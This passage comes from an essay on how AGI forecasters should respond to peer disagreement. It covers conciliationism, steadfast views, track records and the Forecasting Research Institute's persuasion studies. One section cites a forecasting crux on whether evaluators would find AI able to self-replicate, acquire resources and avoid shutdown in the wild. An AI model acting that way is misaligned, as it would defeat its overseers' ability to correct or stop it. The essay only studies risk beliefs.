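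A formal rule can give older results less weight. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated traders who bet more cautiously, as if they held a belief partway between their own and the market's. The market price then behaved as though each result lost about 4% of its influence with every new round, so that after 17 rounds it counted for half as much. The right rate for AI forecasts is unknown, but the field changes a lot in four years.

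Records can mislead even people who see all of them. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists who estimate how often a coin lands heads and can see how well the others predicted past tosses. When the scientists also adopted the opinions of those with the best records, the community became less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too early on the views of a few. Records are therefore safest for weighting opinions that people formed separately.

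### Does an error about test scores carry over to AGI dates?

One side argues that a bad near-term forecast reveals a bad model. A person's forecasts of test scores and of AGI both depend on how fast they think AI improves, so if they underestimate that speed, both forecasts will be too late. Forecasters in tournaments and surveys also mostly underestimated progress, sometimes by a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in Steinhardt's experiment, results on the MATH test fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Some of the mistakes behind such misses, like Todd's assumption that test scores rise by a fixed number of points, would also make an AGI forecast too late. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new mathematical ideas. AI's recent results on open problems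 suggest that, in mathematics at least, the tests were a better guide than he thought.

The other side replies that an AGI date depends both on how fast test scores rise and on how much of general ability the tests measure. Someone with Ege Erdil's view can therefore expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and AGI to take a long time, without contradiction. AI has so far had no large effect on growth or employment, which gives this view some support.

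Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people. If a rival's date was late because they expected test scores to rise slowly, the miss should lower their weight a good deal. If they predicted the scores well and still gave a late date, this part of their record is no reason to give them less weight than anyone else. To tell which case applies, one can ask what scores the rival expected and whether knowing the real scores in advance would have changed their date. Group averages mix the two kinds of people, which is one reason to discount the XPT result by as much as half.

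The size of the discount is also less neutral than the record itself. People with short timelines tend to think that tests measure most of what matters, so they will want a small discount, and people with long timelines will want a large one. If each side picks its own, the weight will again depend on the disputed reasoning. The two sides could agree on a discount before they score anything, or use the whole range in the bottom row of the table, from 56% to 74%.

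### Records that would justify more

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate accuracy records for different types of forecaster. For such a record to justify a much greater weight, somebody outside both camps should fix a large set of questions in advance, and every participant should answer all of them as an individual. MacKay calculates that, for two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by ten percentage points, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. That calculation assumes the questions are about separate events, so 100 questions about language models' test scores would not be enough.

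The most useful questions would test the link between scores and general ability, such as how much paid work AI does without supervision. A few XPT questions that resolve in 2030 come close, including those on labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services. If the camps give clearly different answers to such questions, the results will need a much smaller transfer discount.

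With the discount still at one half, a surprise as large as the one in the XPT multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Four such surprises, each with a separate cause and all favouring the same side, would bring that side's weight to 89%, and a fifth would bring it to 93%.

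## What happens when the two sides exchange reasons

A forecaster's record shows how accurate they have been, but not why their AGI date differs from someone else's. Two forecasters who disagree have to exchange reasons to find that out, and they should do so before either decides how much to revise their date.

### Why exchange comes first

Philosophers discussing peer disagreement usually assume *full disclosure*, which means that the two people have shared all their relevant evidence and arguments, have thought about what they heard, and still disagree. The friends in the restaurant come close to this without much discussion because both can see the bill, but AGI forecasters have to make an effort to share their evidence and arguments.

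Suppose a forecaster's median is 2030, largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, and her rival, whose median is 2050, hasn't read it. His date is almost no evidence about whether she has interpreted the assessment correctly. If he reads it and still says 2050, he has judged the same evidence to be weaker than she did, so his disagreement counts for more.

Compromising before sharing evidence can also give the wrong answer. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 20% chance that AGI arrives by a certain date. One then finds evidence that is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, and the other finds separate evidence that is six times as likely. Their forecasts become 33% and 60%, and averaging them gives about 47%. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they are 12 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then, which supports a forecast of 75%,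 higher than either original forecast.

### Persuasion in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how accurate experts and superforecasters were and whether they could change each other's minds. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to join teams that would write explanations to persuade others to change their views in the right direction. The teams mixed superforecasters with experts and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, competed for cash prizes.

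Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed these stages to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. That page counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other published accounts reverse the two numbers, but the groups were close enough in size that the discrepancy hardly matters.

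After four months, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that "neither side materially moved the other's views". The organisers found this puzzling, since participants had an incentive to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words.

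Some readers and participants doubted that the two sides had really engaged with each other. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. Peter McCluskey, a participant, said he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. Damien Laird, another participant, noticed that his team's discussions dwindled. If these critics are right, the XPT fell well short of full disclosure.

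### A smaller and more focused exchange

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second study in April and May 2023, partly to test these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must show that they can state each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

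The study measured beliefs about risk, not AGI dates. Its main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The Institute recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It found the concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

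Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and met by video every two weeks in pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The partners summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

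| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because of how governments or the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. Only one of the six cited what looks like an argument about the risk itself, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Even at the end, the most worried sceptic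 gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group.

### How much near-term questions could settle

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The Institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants forecast each answer and said how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer were yes. The researchers then calculated how much the two sides could expect to disagree once they knew the answer.

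The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would grow. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink. Both thought METR probably wouldn't find these abilities, so they could expect their disagreement to shrink by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term crux could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups.

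A different question would probably have pushed the groups further apart: whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Since most people thought the researchers probably wouldn't do this, the most likely result was that the concerned group would become slightly more worried and the sceptics' estimates would stay the same.

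### What the study found about timelines

The groups agreed about one AI milestone and disagreed by centuries about another. The table gives their median answers. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. "Severe harm" covers human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a large fall in human well-being.

| Forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
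|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

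The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. Both groups saw a substantial chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, but the concerned group expected most of it this century. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights the finding that even some sceptics take the long-run danger seriously.

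The two groups largely agree about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100, so that question cannot explain their disagreement over catastrophe. Assuming that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the concerned group's 20% forecast implies about a 23% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if powerful AI arrives by then, while the sceptics' 0.12% implies about 0.13%. The groups' failure to converge on risk therefore doesn't show that people with short and long AGI timelines would fail to converge on dates. The groups may also have had different timelines despite agreeing about 2100, since forecasters with medians of 2035 and 2070 could both give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by then.

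Their timelines differed mainly because they expected different things to happen after AI became good at most cognitive work. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, as with self-driving cars, and thought physical skills would take longer than cognitive ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants thought that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research and could act through people or computers without robots. Erdil and Barnett disagreed about similar questions.

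### Were the participants stubborn?

The sceptics' median barely changed after a typical 80 hours of work, which could suggest that they had made up their minds in advance. The Institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already taken part in the XPT without raising their forecasts above 1%. A group chosen this way may be harder to persuade than most forecasters.

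But several people did change their forecasts in response to news. The sceptics also named evidence that would move them. If METR found the dangerous abilities, their median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people may not update as they say they will, but in their example some people updated more than they had said they would. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, and then some of them became less worried because of how policymakers responded.

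### Did they have reasons the other side could not assess?

The participants understood each other's arguments well enough that, in a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Sceptics knew that concerned participants thought it would be hard to make AI reliably pursue human goals, and concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be hard to kill everyone. Most people in each group were satisfied with the other group, although some complained of misunderstandings.

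Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. Each side also thought that the other's outcome required a long chain of events. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of all the steps needed for extinction, and concerned participants did the same for survival. Nothing they could look up in 2023 would show which historical comparison was better, so they could share these reasons fully and still not settle how strong they were.

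Participants also did not always share their full reasons. One concerned participant believed that cleverly combining existing methods, with more computing power, would be enough for superintelligence, but was "not comfortable with speculating in much more detail in a relatively public setting". This kind of reason would matter to someone with a long timeline, but the sceptics could not assess it without the details. People who work at AI companies will often have to hold back such reasons.

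### Did they rightly stop seeing each other as peers?

For each group, the most informative near-term question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030, and the concerned group's was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their own estimates at all. One explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups did not trust each other's reasoning enough to update much on each other's opinions.

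This distrust explains much of the deadlock, but that doesn't show it was justified. It may also predate the exchange. Under the independence principle, a sceptic may not discount a concerned participant merely for finding the disputed arguments convincing. The sceptic could point out that long theoretical arguments about new technologies have often failed, but the concerned participant could reply that forecasts based on past rates of change have missed abrupt changes. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accepted that either way of reasoning can fail. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate across the XPT questions that have resolved, which gives neither side a strong independent reason to consider the other less reliable.

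I think the best explanation is that each side had reasons whose strength the other could not assess, which made them trust each other's judgement less. Stubbornness may have contributed, but 22 people chosen for their strong views are too few to show how much. Whether someone may keep their view when a peer still disagrees after they have shared all their reasons is a separate philosophical question.

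### What an exchange should produce

Two AGI forecasters can have a useful exchange even if neither changes their date. They should first agree on the wording of a written list of the premises they dispute, such as whether AI will soon automate most AI research or whether physical tasks will delay its effects. Each should also be able to state the other's reasons in terms the other accepts.

Next, they should turn as many of these premises as possible into predictions with dates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested one way of finding good questions, using interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk. A timeline dispute needs far fewer, but neutral people should be able to judge the answers. One question in the adversarial collaboration depended instead on whether a panel chosen by the concerned team would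 agree that someone had solved the alignment problem in principle. A yes would have cut the median concerned forecast to 2% and left the median sceptic's forecast unchanged.

For each prediction, both forecasters should record how each possible answer would change their timeline. Suppose they are forecasting whether AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2035. They choose as a crux whether, by the end of 2028, AI will complete month-long software projects for paying customers without human help. Their record might look like this:

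| | Short-timeline forecaster | Long-timeline forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer in 2028 is yes | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of such AI by 2035, as of now | 60% | 20% |
| The same chance if the answer is yes | 75% | 50% |
| The same chance if the answer is no | 45% | 12.5% |

They now disagree by 40 percentage points. A yes would reduce the gap to 25 points and a no to 32.5, so either answer to this crux would bring them closer. To be consistent, each person's current forecast must equal the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. The long-timeline forecaster's numbers in the table meet this requirement, since 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 20%.

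Forecasters should take their time over these estimates. The adversarial collaboration asked participants how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37%. On a later version of the question, which allowed about an hour, the concerned group's median was 17%, below its starting forecast.

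When either forecaster later changes their date, they should write down whether an argument or an event changed their mind. Otherwise they may credit the exchange with a change that would have happened without it, as with the three participants who became less worried because of the public and political response to AI.

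## The case for moving toward the other side

Two forecasters can share every reason they can and still give different dates for AGI. Conciliationists think each should then become less confident in their own date, even if neither can find a mistake in their own reasoning.

### The argument

The argument comes mainly from Christensen, Elga and the philosopher Richard Feldman. It runs roughly as follows:

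1. Before either of us answered, I had good reason to think my rival as likely as I was to get this question right.
2. My rival has reached a different answer from similar evidence, so at least one of us has probably made a mistake.
3. Leaving aside the reasoning we dispute, I have no reason to think that the mistake is my rival's and not mine.
4. So I should think the mistake is as likely to be mine.
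5. So I should become less confident in my answer and move toward my rival's.

King lists Feldman among the main defenders of the view that someone who believes a claim must suspend judgement when an acknowledged peer disagrees. Christensen and Elga defend a version in which people instead adjust their confidence by degrees. This version suits AGI forecasts better because a timeline is already a spread of probabilities.

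The third premise is the one people resist, because their own reasoning still seems convincing to them. Christensen answers by considering his two equally skilled meteorologists before they have looked at the data. Suppose someone asks them which is more likely to be wrong if one says 55% and the other says 45%. Each should answer that they are equally likely to be wrong. Each also knows that, if this happens, their own argument will seem convincing to them. When they later disagree in this way, they learn nothing from finding their own argument convincing, because they had already allowed for it.

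A peer's disagreement gives a forecaster reason to move toward the other side even if she has reasoned correctly. Christensen imagines a diner who correctly works out that each share of the bill is $43, but then hears 17 experts at mental arithmetic all say $45. It would be irrational for him to stay as confident as before. Or suppose a doctor works out a dose and then learns that she had taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. She should ask someone to check the dose even if she is in the unaffected 1%, because she can't tell that she is. A peer's disagreement is much weaker evidence of error than the drug, but it is evidence of the same kind.

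Christensen also argues that full peers should move about halfway. One doctor gives diagnosis A 65% and diagnosis B 35%, and his colleague gives the reverse. If he knew that her judgement was slightly more reliable than his, he should treat the patient for B, so he should think B more likely than A. Since a slight advantage on her side should move him past 50%, equal reliability should move him to 50%.

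Informed forecasters can't each keep their own date for AGI just because, as people often say, they can reasonably disagree. Christensen uses the doctors to show why. Suppose the treatment for A is extremely painful. The first doctor can hardly tell his colleague that the evidence supports her view as well as his, but that he will order the painful treatment because A is his view. If her way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate as his, he has no reason to expect his own to do better this time. And even if the evidence permits a range of reasonable answers, a very large disagreement suggests that at least one answer lies outside it.

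The two sides can have reason to move toward each other even if their evidence differs. If two people poll different but comparable groups of voters and get conflicting results, Christensen thinks each should move toward the other's result unless there is a special reason to trust one poll more. Lifland and Naam are in a similar position if METR's findings on Anthropic are roughly as informative as the figures from OpenAI and Google. They could disagree about whether they are, but neither can assume that the evidence from the companies he cites is more informative.

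### Bootstrapping

Elga supports the equal-weight view by showing what would follow if it were false. You and a friend watch a series of horse races, and at the start you think the two of you are equally good at seeing which horse wins. Neither of you learns the official results. Suppose that, whenever you disagree, you are entitled to be 70% confident that you saw correctly.

After 20 disagreements, you should expect to have been right in 14 of them. If the races are independent and one of you was right each time, you should be about 95% confident that you were right more often than your friend. After 100 disagreements, you should be almost certain of it. You would then have strong evidence that you are the better judge, even though you only compared your answers with hers and assumed that most of the mistakes were hers. Your friend could use the same method to conclude that she is the better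 judge.

Philosophers call this sort of reasoning bootstrapping. Elga compares it to testing your colour vision by looking at many walls and noting that each one is the colour it appears to be. He thinks the reasoning is just as absurd if you really are the better judge, because it gives you no evidence that you are. The argument also rules out giving a peer's view more weight than your own, since you could then conclude in the same way that you are the worse judge.

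AGI forecasters are especially prone to this mistake because most of their disputes haven't been resolved yet. Someone with a short timeline may disagree with a rival about AI research in 2030, employment in 2035 and economic growth in 2040, and conclude each time that the rival is wrong again. These disagreements provide no evidence about who forecasts better until the questions resolve. The settled questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament do provide such evidence, because their results didn't depend on either side's judgment.

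The bootstrapping objection applies only to people who accept that a rival is their peer and then favour themselves anyway, so it doesn't apply to someone who, before the dispute began, had a good independent reason to trust their own judgement more.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord applies similar reasoning to AGI in his Forethought essay. He thinks most people should hold broad timelines rather than ask whether short or long ones are correct, because very capable, informed people have disagreed for years. To confine AGI to a narrow range of dates, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of your peers sees the matter more clearly than you do. But a single peer will see it more clearly about half the time, and the chance is higher with several peers, since each of five equally good forecasters will be the most accurate only one time in five. Ord adds that the people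 who disagree come from different fields, each with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

Ord's second reason is that many leading forecasters already have broad timelines. Epoch AI summarised the main estimates in 2023, and Ord observes that each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. He thinks simply mixing the three overlapping forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made that year would be a fairly good approach.

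His argument therefore counts most against narrow timelines, which some people in both camps hold. In early 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would "almost certainly" arrive no later than 2030. At the other extreme, a quarter of the AI researchers in Adamczewski's reanalysis almost ruled out full automation by 2048.

A broader timeline can still have the same median, however. Suppose a forecaster moves from the first row of probabilities below to the second.

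| | By the end of 2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Broader forecast | 50% | 20% | 30% |

She now takes late dates much more seriously, but her median is still 2030. This may satisfy Ord's argument, which is about the width of her distribution. It would not satisfy the equal-weight view if a peer gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, because she would still give it 50%. To move toward the peer, she would have to lower that probability, which would make her median later.

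If a forecaster's median is 2038 and she has equally good peers with medians of 2030 and 2050, taking both seriously will widen her range a lot but may hardly change her median. Forecasters near either end usually have to move their medians the most.

Ord warns that a broad timeline doesn't entitle people to pick whichever date they like within it. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't erupt just because that outcome is also credible.

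### Modesty as a general policy

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends conciliation as a policy for almost every question. Lewis argues that your own impression that something is true should count for no more than the same impression in someone equally capable.

In Lewis's main example, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, his peer, is 40% confident. They have told each other everything they noticed. Oliver hasn't seen the tree and knows only their two probabilities and that they are peers, so he estimates 60%. Lewis thinks that over thousands of such cases Oliver would do better than either of them. Suppose the probability the evidence supports is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. Oliver is then always off by 20 points, for a squared error of 0.04. Adam is either exactly right or off by 40 points, for an average squared error of 0.08, and so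 is Beatrice. Adam and Beatrice could do as well as Oliver by also answering 60%.

Lewis's practical advice is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. For AGI, this advice leads to much the same conclusion as Ord's argument, because superforecasters, academics and lab researchers all disagree among themselves.

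Lewis asks anyone who wants to dismiss the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that the experts are biased isn't enough. A critic might say that lab researchers want to believe in AGI because they own shares in AI companies, but the critic may be biased too, and the researchers may still know more. Lewis is almost as sceptical of private evidence. He advises people who think they have some to estimate what the experts would think after seeing it, allow for their own tendency to overrate it, and publish it if they can. METR's assessment, which moved Kokotajlo by about a year, came close to testing how experts would respond to Anthropic's internal evidence. An Anthropic employee who expected that evidence to persuade everyone with a long timeline should now be less confident that it would.

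The policy becomes harder to follow when it is unclear who the experts are. Lewis admits that deciding which groups to trust, and how much, can come close to judging the original question yourself. In the AGI case, someone who thinks the answer depends mostly on engineering will consult different people from someone who thinks it depends mostly on economics.

Scott Alexander partly follows the policy, giving some weight to the forecasts of people who disagree with him but not as much as he gives his own. On Astral Codex Ten, he leaves a quarter of his probability for dates after 2045, partly because some smart people, including the *AI as Normal Technology* team, think such dates are possible. He also gives other reasons, such as a general suspicion that he may be fundamentally wrong, and doesn't say how much each one contributes. Between two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, he prefers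 Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly out of caution about unusual views and partly because he agrees with Lifland more when they talk.

### Does conciliation throw away the arguments?

If a forecaster spends a year studying how AI could speed up AI research and must then move her forecast halfway toward that of someone who is unconvinced, the year's work may seem wasted.

Elga replies that everyone should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, whatever they think about peers. His rule applies after that, when you either don't know your rival's reasons or don't find them compelling. Lewis adds that each person's probability already reflects the arguments they know. If Adam moves to 60% and then adjusts upward because the leaves look so much like oak leaves, he counts that evidence twice.

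Moving toward the other side doesn't require the forecaster to stop working on her own argument. Lewis recommends keeping an independent impression alongside an all-things-considered view. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own view of the economy as a researcher but thinks he should carry out the consensus policy if he became dictator. Likewise, a forecaster can keep developing the case for AGI by 2030 while planning her life around a later and broader timeline.

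This answers the objection only for people who have already exchanged their evidence. Many AGI forecasters still have reasons they haven't shared, so for them moving halfway is at best provisional.

### Does the view defeat itself?

Conciliationism is itself disputed, and *More hope for conciliationism* reports that philosophers have given it largely negative attention since its introduction. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that this creates a difficulty for the equal-weight view, because anyone who holds the view will have peers who reject it and must therefore become less confident in it.

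The equal-weight view can have inconsistent requirements, which is a worse problem than a loss of confidence. Suppose it requires a forecaster to lower her probability from 70% to 40%, but also to defer to philosophers who would have her stay at 70%. She can't do both. Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, accepts that this refutes any view on which we must always move toward our peers' opinions. He proposes a partly conciliatory view instead, on which we should do so on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

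Elga argues that this exception isn't arbitrary by comparing it to a consumer magazine that rates toasters and cars strictly but always rates itself the best consumer magazine. If a reader complains that the editors are making an exception for themselves, they can reply that recommending a toaster means presenting the recommendation as a good one, and they can't consistently do that while ranking a magazine with contrary advice above their own.

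The reply makes the view consistent, but it requires defenders to hold firm against capable philosophers on one disputed question, even though the reasoning from the restaurant case seems to apply there too. Someone who always holds firm can also claim to be consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer Elga's view. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, argues that conciliationism faces a similar problem that most replies to the original one don't solve.

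Lewis accepts the same exception and admits that it is inelegant. He thinks milder forms of conciliation have similar problems, and that the views that avoid them tend to be the least plausible. One such view is that you should ignore disagreement altogether, which would mean you needn't reconsider your belief that the rubbish collection is on Thursday when all your neighbours have put their bins out on Tuesday.

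The objection is stronger against conciliation as a universal rule than against its use in forecasting. Two meteorologists with equal records can see why they should take each other's forecasts seriously without a theory that covers every dispute, including disputes among philosophers. An AGI forecaster can reason the same way if she has good grounds for thinking her rival is a peer.

### What each camp would have to change

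Suppose two forecasters accept that they are peers and have shared what evidence they can. One gives AGI a 70% chance by the end of 2030 and the other gives it 10%. On the equal-weight view, both should end up near 40%. Neither can then treat AGI by 2030 as the likely outcome or as a remote one. Anyone who based plans on either original forecast should revise them if a 40% chance would call for different plans.

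Forecasters who accept only that they are nearly peers should still move toward each other, but less far. Elga's general rule is to defer to someone in proportion to how likely you thought beforehand that they would be right if you disagreed. On a simple weighted average, a forecaster at 70% who disagrees with one at 10%, and gives herself a 60% chance of being the better judge, should move to 46%. Even if she gives herself an 80% chance, she should move to 58%.

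Elga also notes that someone can be your peer on one subject and not on another. A lab researcher might reasonably trust his own view of when AI will be able to do most office work, but defer to economists on how long employers will take to use it. Alexander does something like this with his ten-year median for that delay, which he jokes won't make the experts shout at him too much. A forecaster may therefore have to move a long way toward the economists if his definition of AGI includes widespread use, but hardly at all if he is forecasting only what AI can do.

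A forecaster may not know whether a rival is her peer. Suppose she is at 70% and he is at 10%, and she thinks there is an even chance that he is her peer and an even chance that his opinion is worthless. She should then move to 55%, halfway between the 40% she would adopt if he were a peer and the 70% she would keep if his opinion were worthless. If he thinks the same about her, he should rise to 25%, and their disagreement shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30.

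## The case for holding firm

Some philosophers think that a forecaster who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 may keep most or all of that confidence after hearing a peer say 10%. Their arguments differ, and a forecaster can accept one while rejecting the others.

### Kelly's right-reasons view

Kelly, who defines peers as equals in evidence and intellectual virtue, argues in the same paper that a peer's disagreement is not by itself a reason to change your mind. Kelly holds that what you should believe depends on what the shared evidence supports, so the person who has read it correctly may keep their belief and the other should change theirs. Philosophers call this strongly steadfast position the right-reasons view. Kelly compares peers to equally skilled chess players, who don't draw every game. A forecaster who holds firm need only think she has done better than her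 rival on this question, and she can still regard him as her equal in general.

Kelly also asks why actual disagreement should worry us more than possible disagreement. If a tyrant killed everyone who rejected a view, the survivors would all agree, but the arguments for the view would be no better. Likewise, if every forecaster with a long timeline left the field, the case for AGI by 2030 would be no stronger. Kelly thinks any threat to a belief comes from the reasons that dissenters have or could have. A conciliationist can reply that anyone can imagine a dissenter on any question, even a simple sum. But when a capable person actually disagrees, a forecaster learns that careful people can read the evidence differently, which is a reason for the forecaster to check their own reading of it.

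### Kelly's total-evidence view

Kelly later gave up part of this position. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time. The proof is sound, but each colleague independently judges it unsound. Kelly now thinks she should become less certain, and that even the first colleague's verdict should have lowered her confidence a little. On his total-evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and your peers' judgments of it.

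Suppose Nadia and Owen are peers who have the same evidence about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. Nadia says 80% and Owen says 20%, and one of them has read the evidence correctly. The table shows the probabilities they should adopt under each view.

| View | If the evidence supports 20% | If the evidence supports 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Both move to 50% | Both move to 50% |
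| Right reasons | Owen stays at 20% and Nadia joins him | Nadia stays at 80% and Owen joins her |
| Total evidence | Both end up between 20% and 50% | Both end up between 50% and 80% |

Kelly's main objection to the equal-weight view, illustrated in its row, is that once Nadia and Owen have announced their forecasts, the view makes the evidence they spent years studying irrelevant to what they should believe.

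He gives no formula for where in the range they should end up. One of his reasons for them to move at all is that the two opinions, though equally strong and opposed, are part of the total evidence and so pull the probability toward 50%. This isn't convincing, because two equally strong pieces of evidence on opposite sides would normally cancel out and leave the probability where it was. His better reason is that even if Owen has read the evidence correctly, he can't be certain of it, and Nadia's disagreement gives him some reason to doubt it.

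Kelly also worries about what the equal-weight view implies for people who largely agree. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of only 30%, but two colleagues with short timelines have put it at 70% and 90%. On the equal-weight view, they should both move to 80% when they compare estimates, and 80% is then reasonable for them. Kelly finds it implausible that two people could make a baseless opinion reasonable by discovering that they share it. The same problem arises for two colleagues with long timelines who start at 2% and 10%, so it matters for forecasters in either camp who mostly talk to their own side.

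Kelly accepts, however, that when enough peers judge the evidence independently, their opinions can outweigh it, and his view then has much the same result as giving each peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. Many informed people have forecast AGI, and the evidence about its date is far less conclusive than a proof. This suggests that Kelly's later view would require forecasters to move substantially toward their peers' estimates, though less so the more those peers have copied one another.

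*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* replies to Kelly that even someone at the rationally correct probability should give a peer's view equal weight, because the two have the same evidence and reason equally well. On this view, Owen should move to 50% even if he was right to say 20%. The paper defends the rule more tentatively for the person who misread the evidence.

Christensen also thinks that people who have reasoned correctly should revise their views when a peer disagrees, but he admits in an interview with the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM that a colleague's opinion can be a strange kind of evidence. If he has deduced a conclusion from certain premises, his colleague's opinion doesn't affect whether it follows.

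Feldman, an early defender of suspending judgement, has moved closer to Kelly. In a paper on evidence about one's own evidence (2009), he argues that no general principle about disagreement is true except that people should follow their evidence. He adds that learning about the significance of their evidence can greatly affect what people should believe, so his view doesn't justify forecasters in ignoring each other.

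### More than one rational timeline

Nadia and Owen may both have read the evidence correctly. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can allow more than one rational response, partly because people start from different assumptions. Suppose that before looking at the recent evidence, Nadia gave AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, because she expects AI to speed up its own development. Owen gave it about 6%, because most technologies have taken decades to mature. They agree that the recent evidence is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, Nadia should now be at 80% and Owen at about 20%.

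Nadia and Owen disagree by 60 percentage points about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, even though they agree on what the new evidence shows. If they then saw much stronger evidence, ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't, their estimates would move closer, to 98% for Nadia and 71% for Owen.

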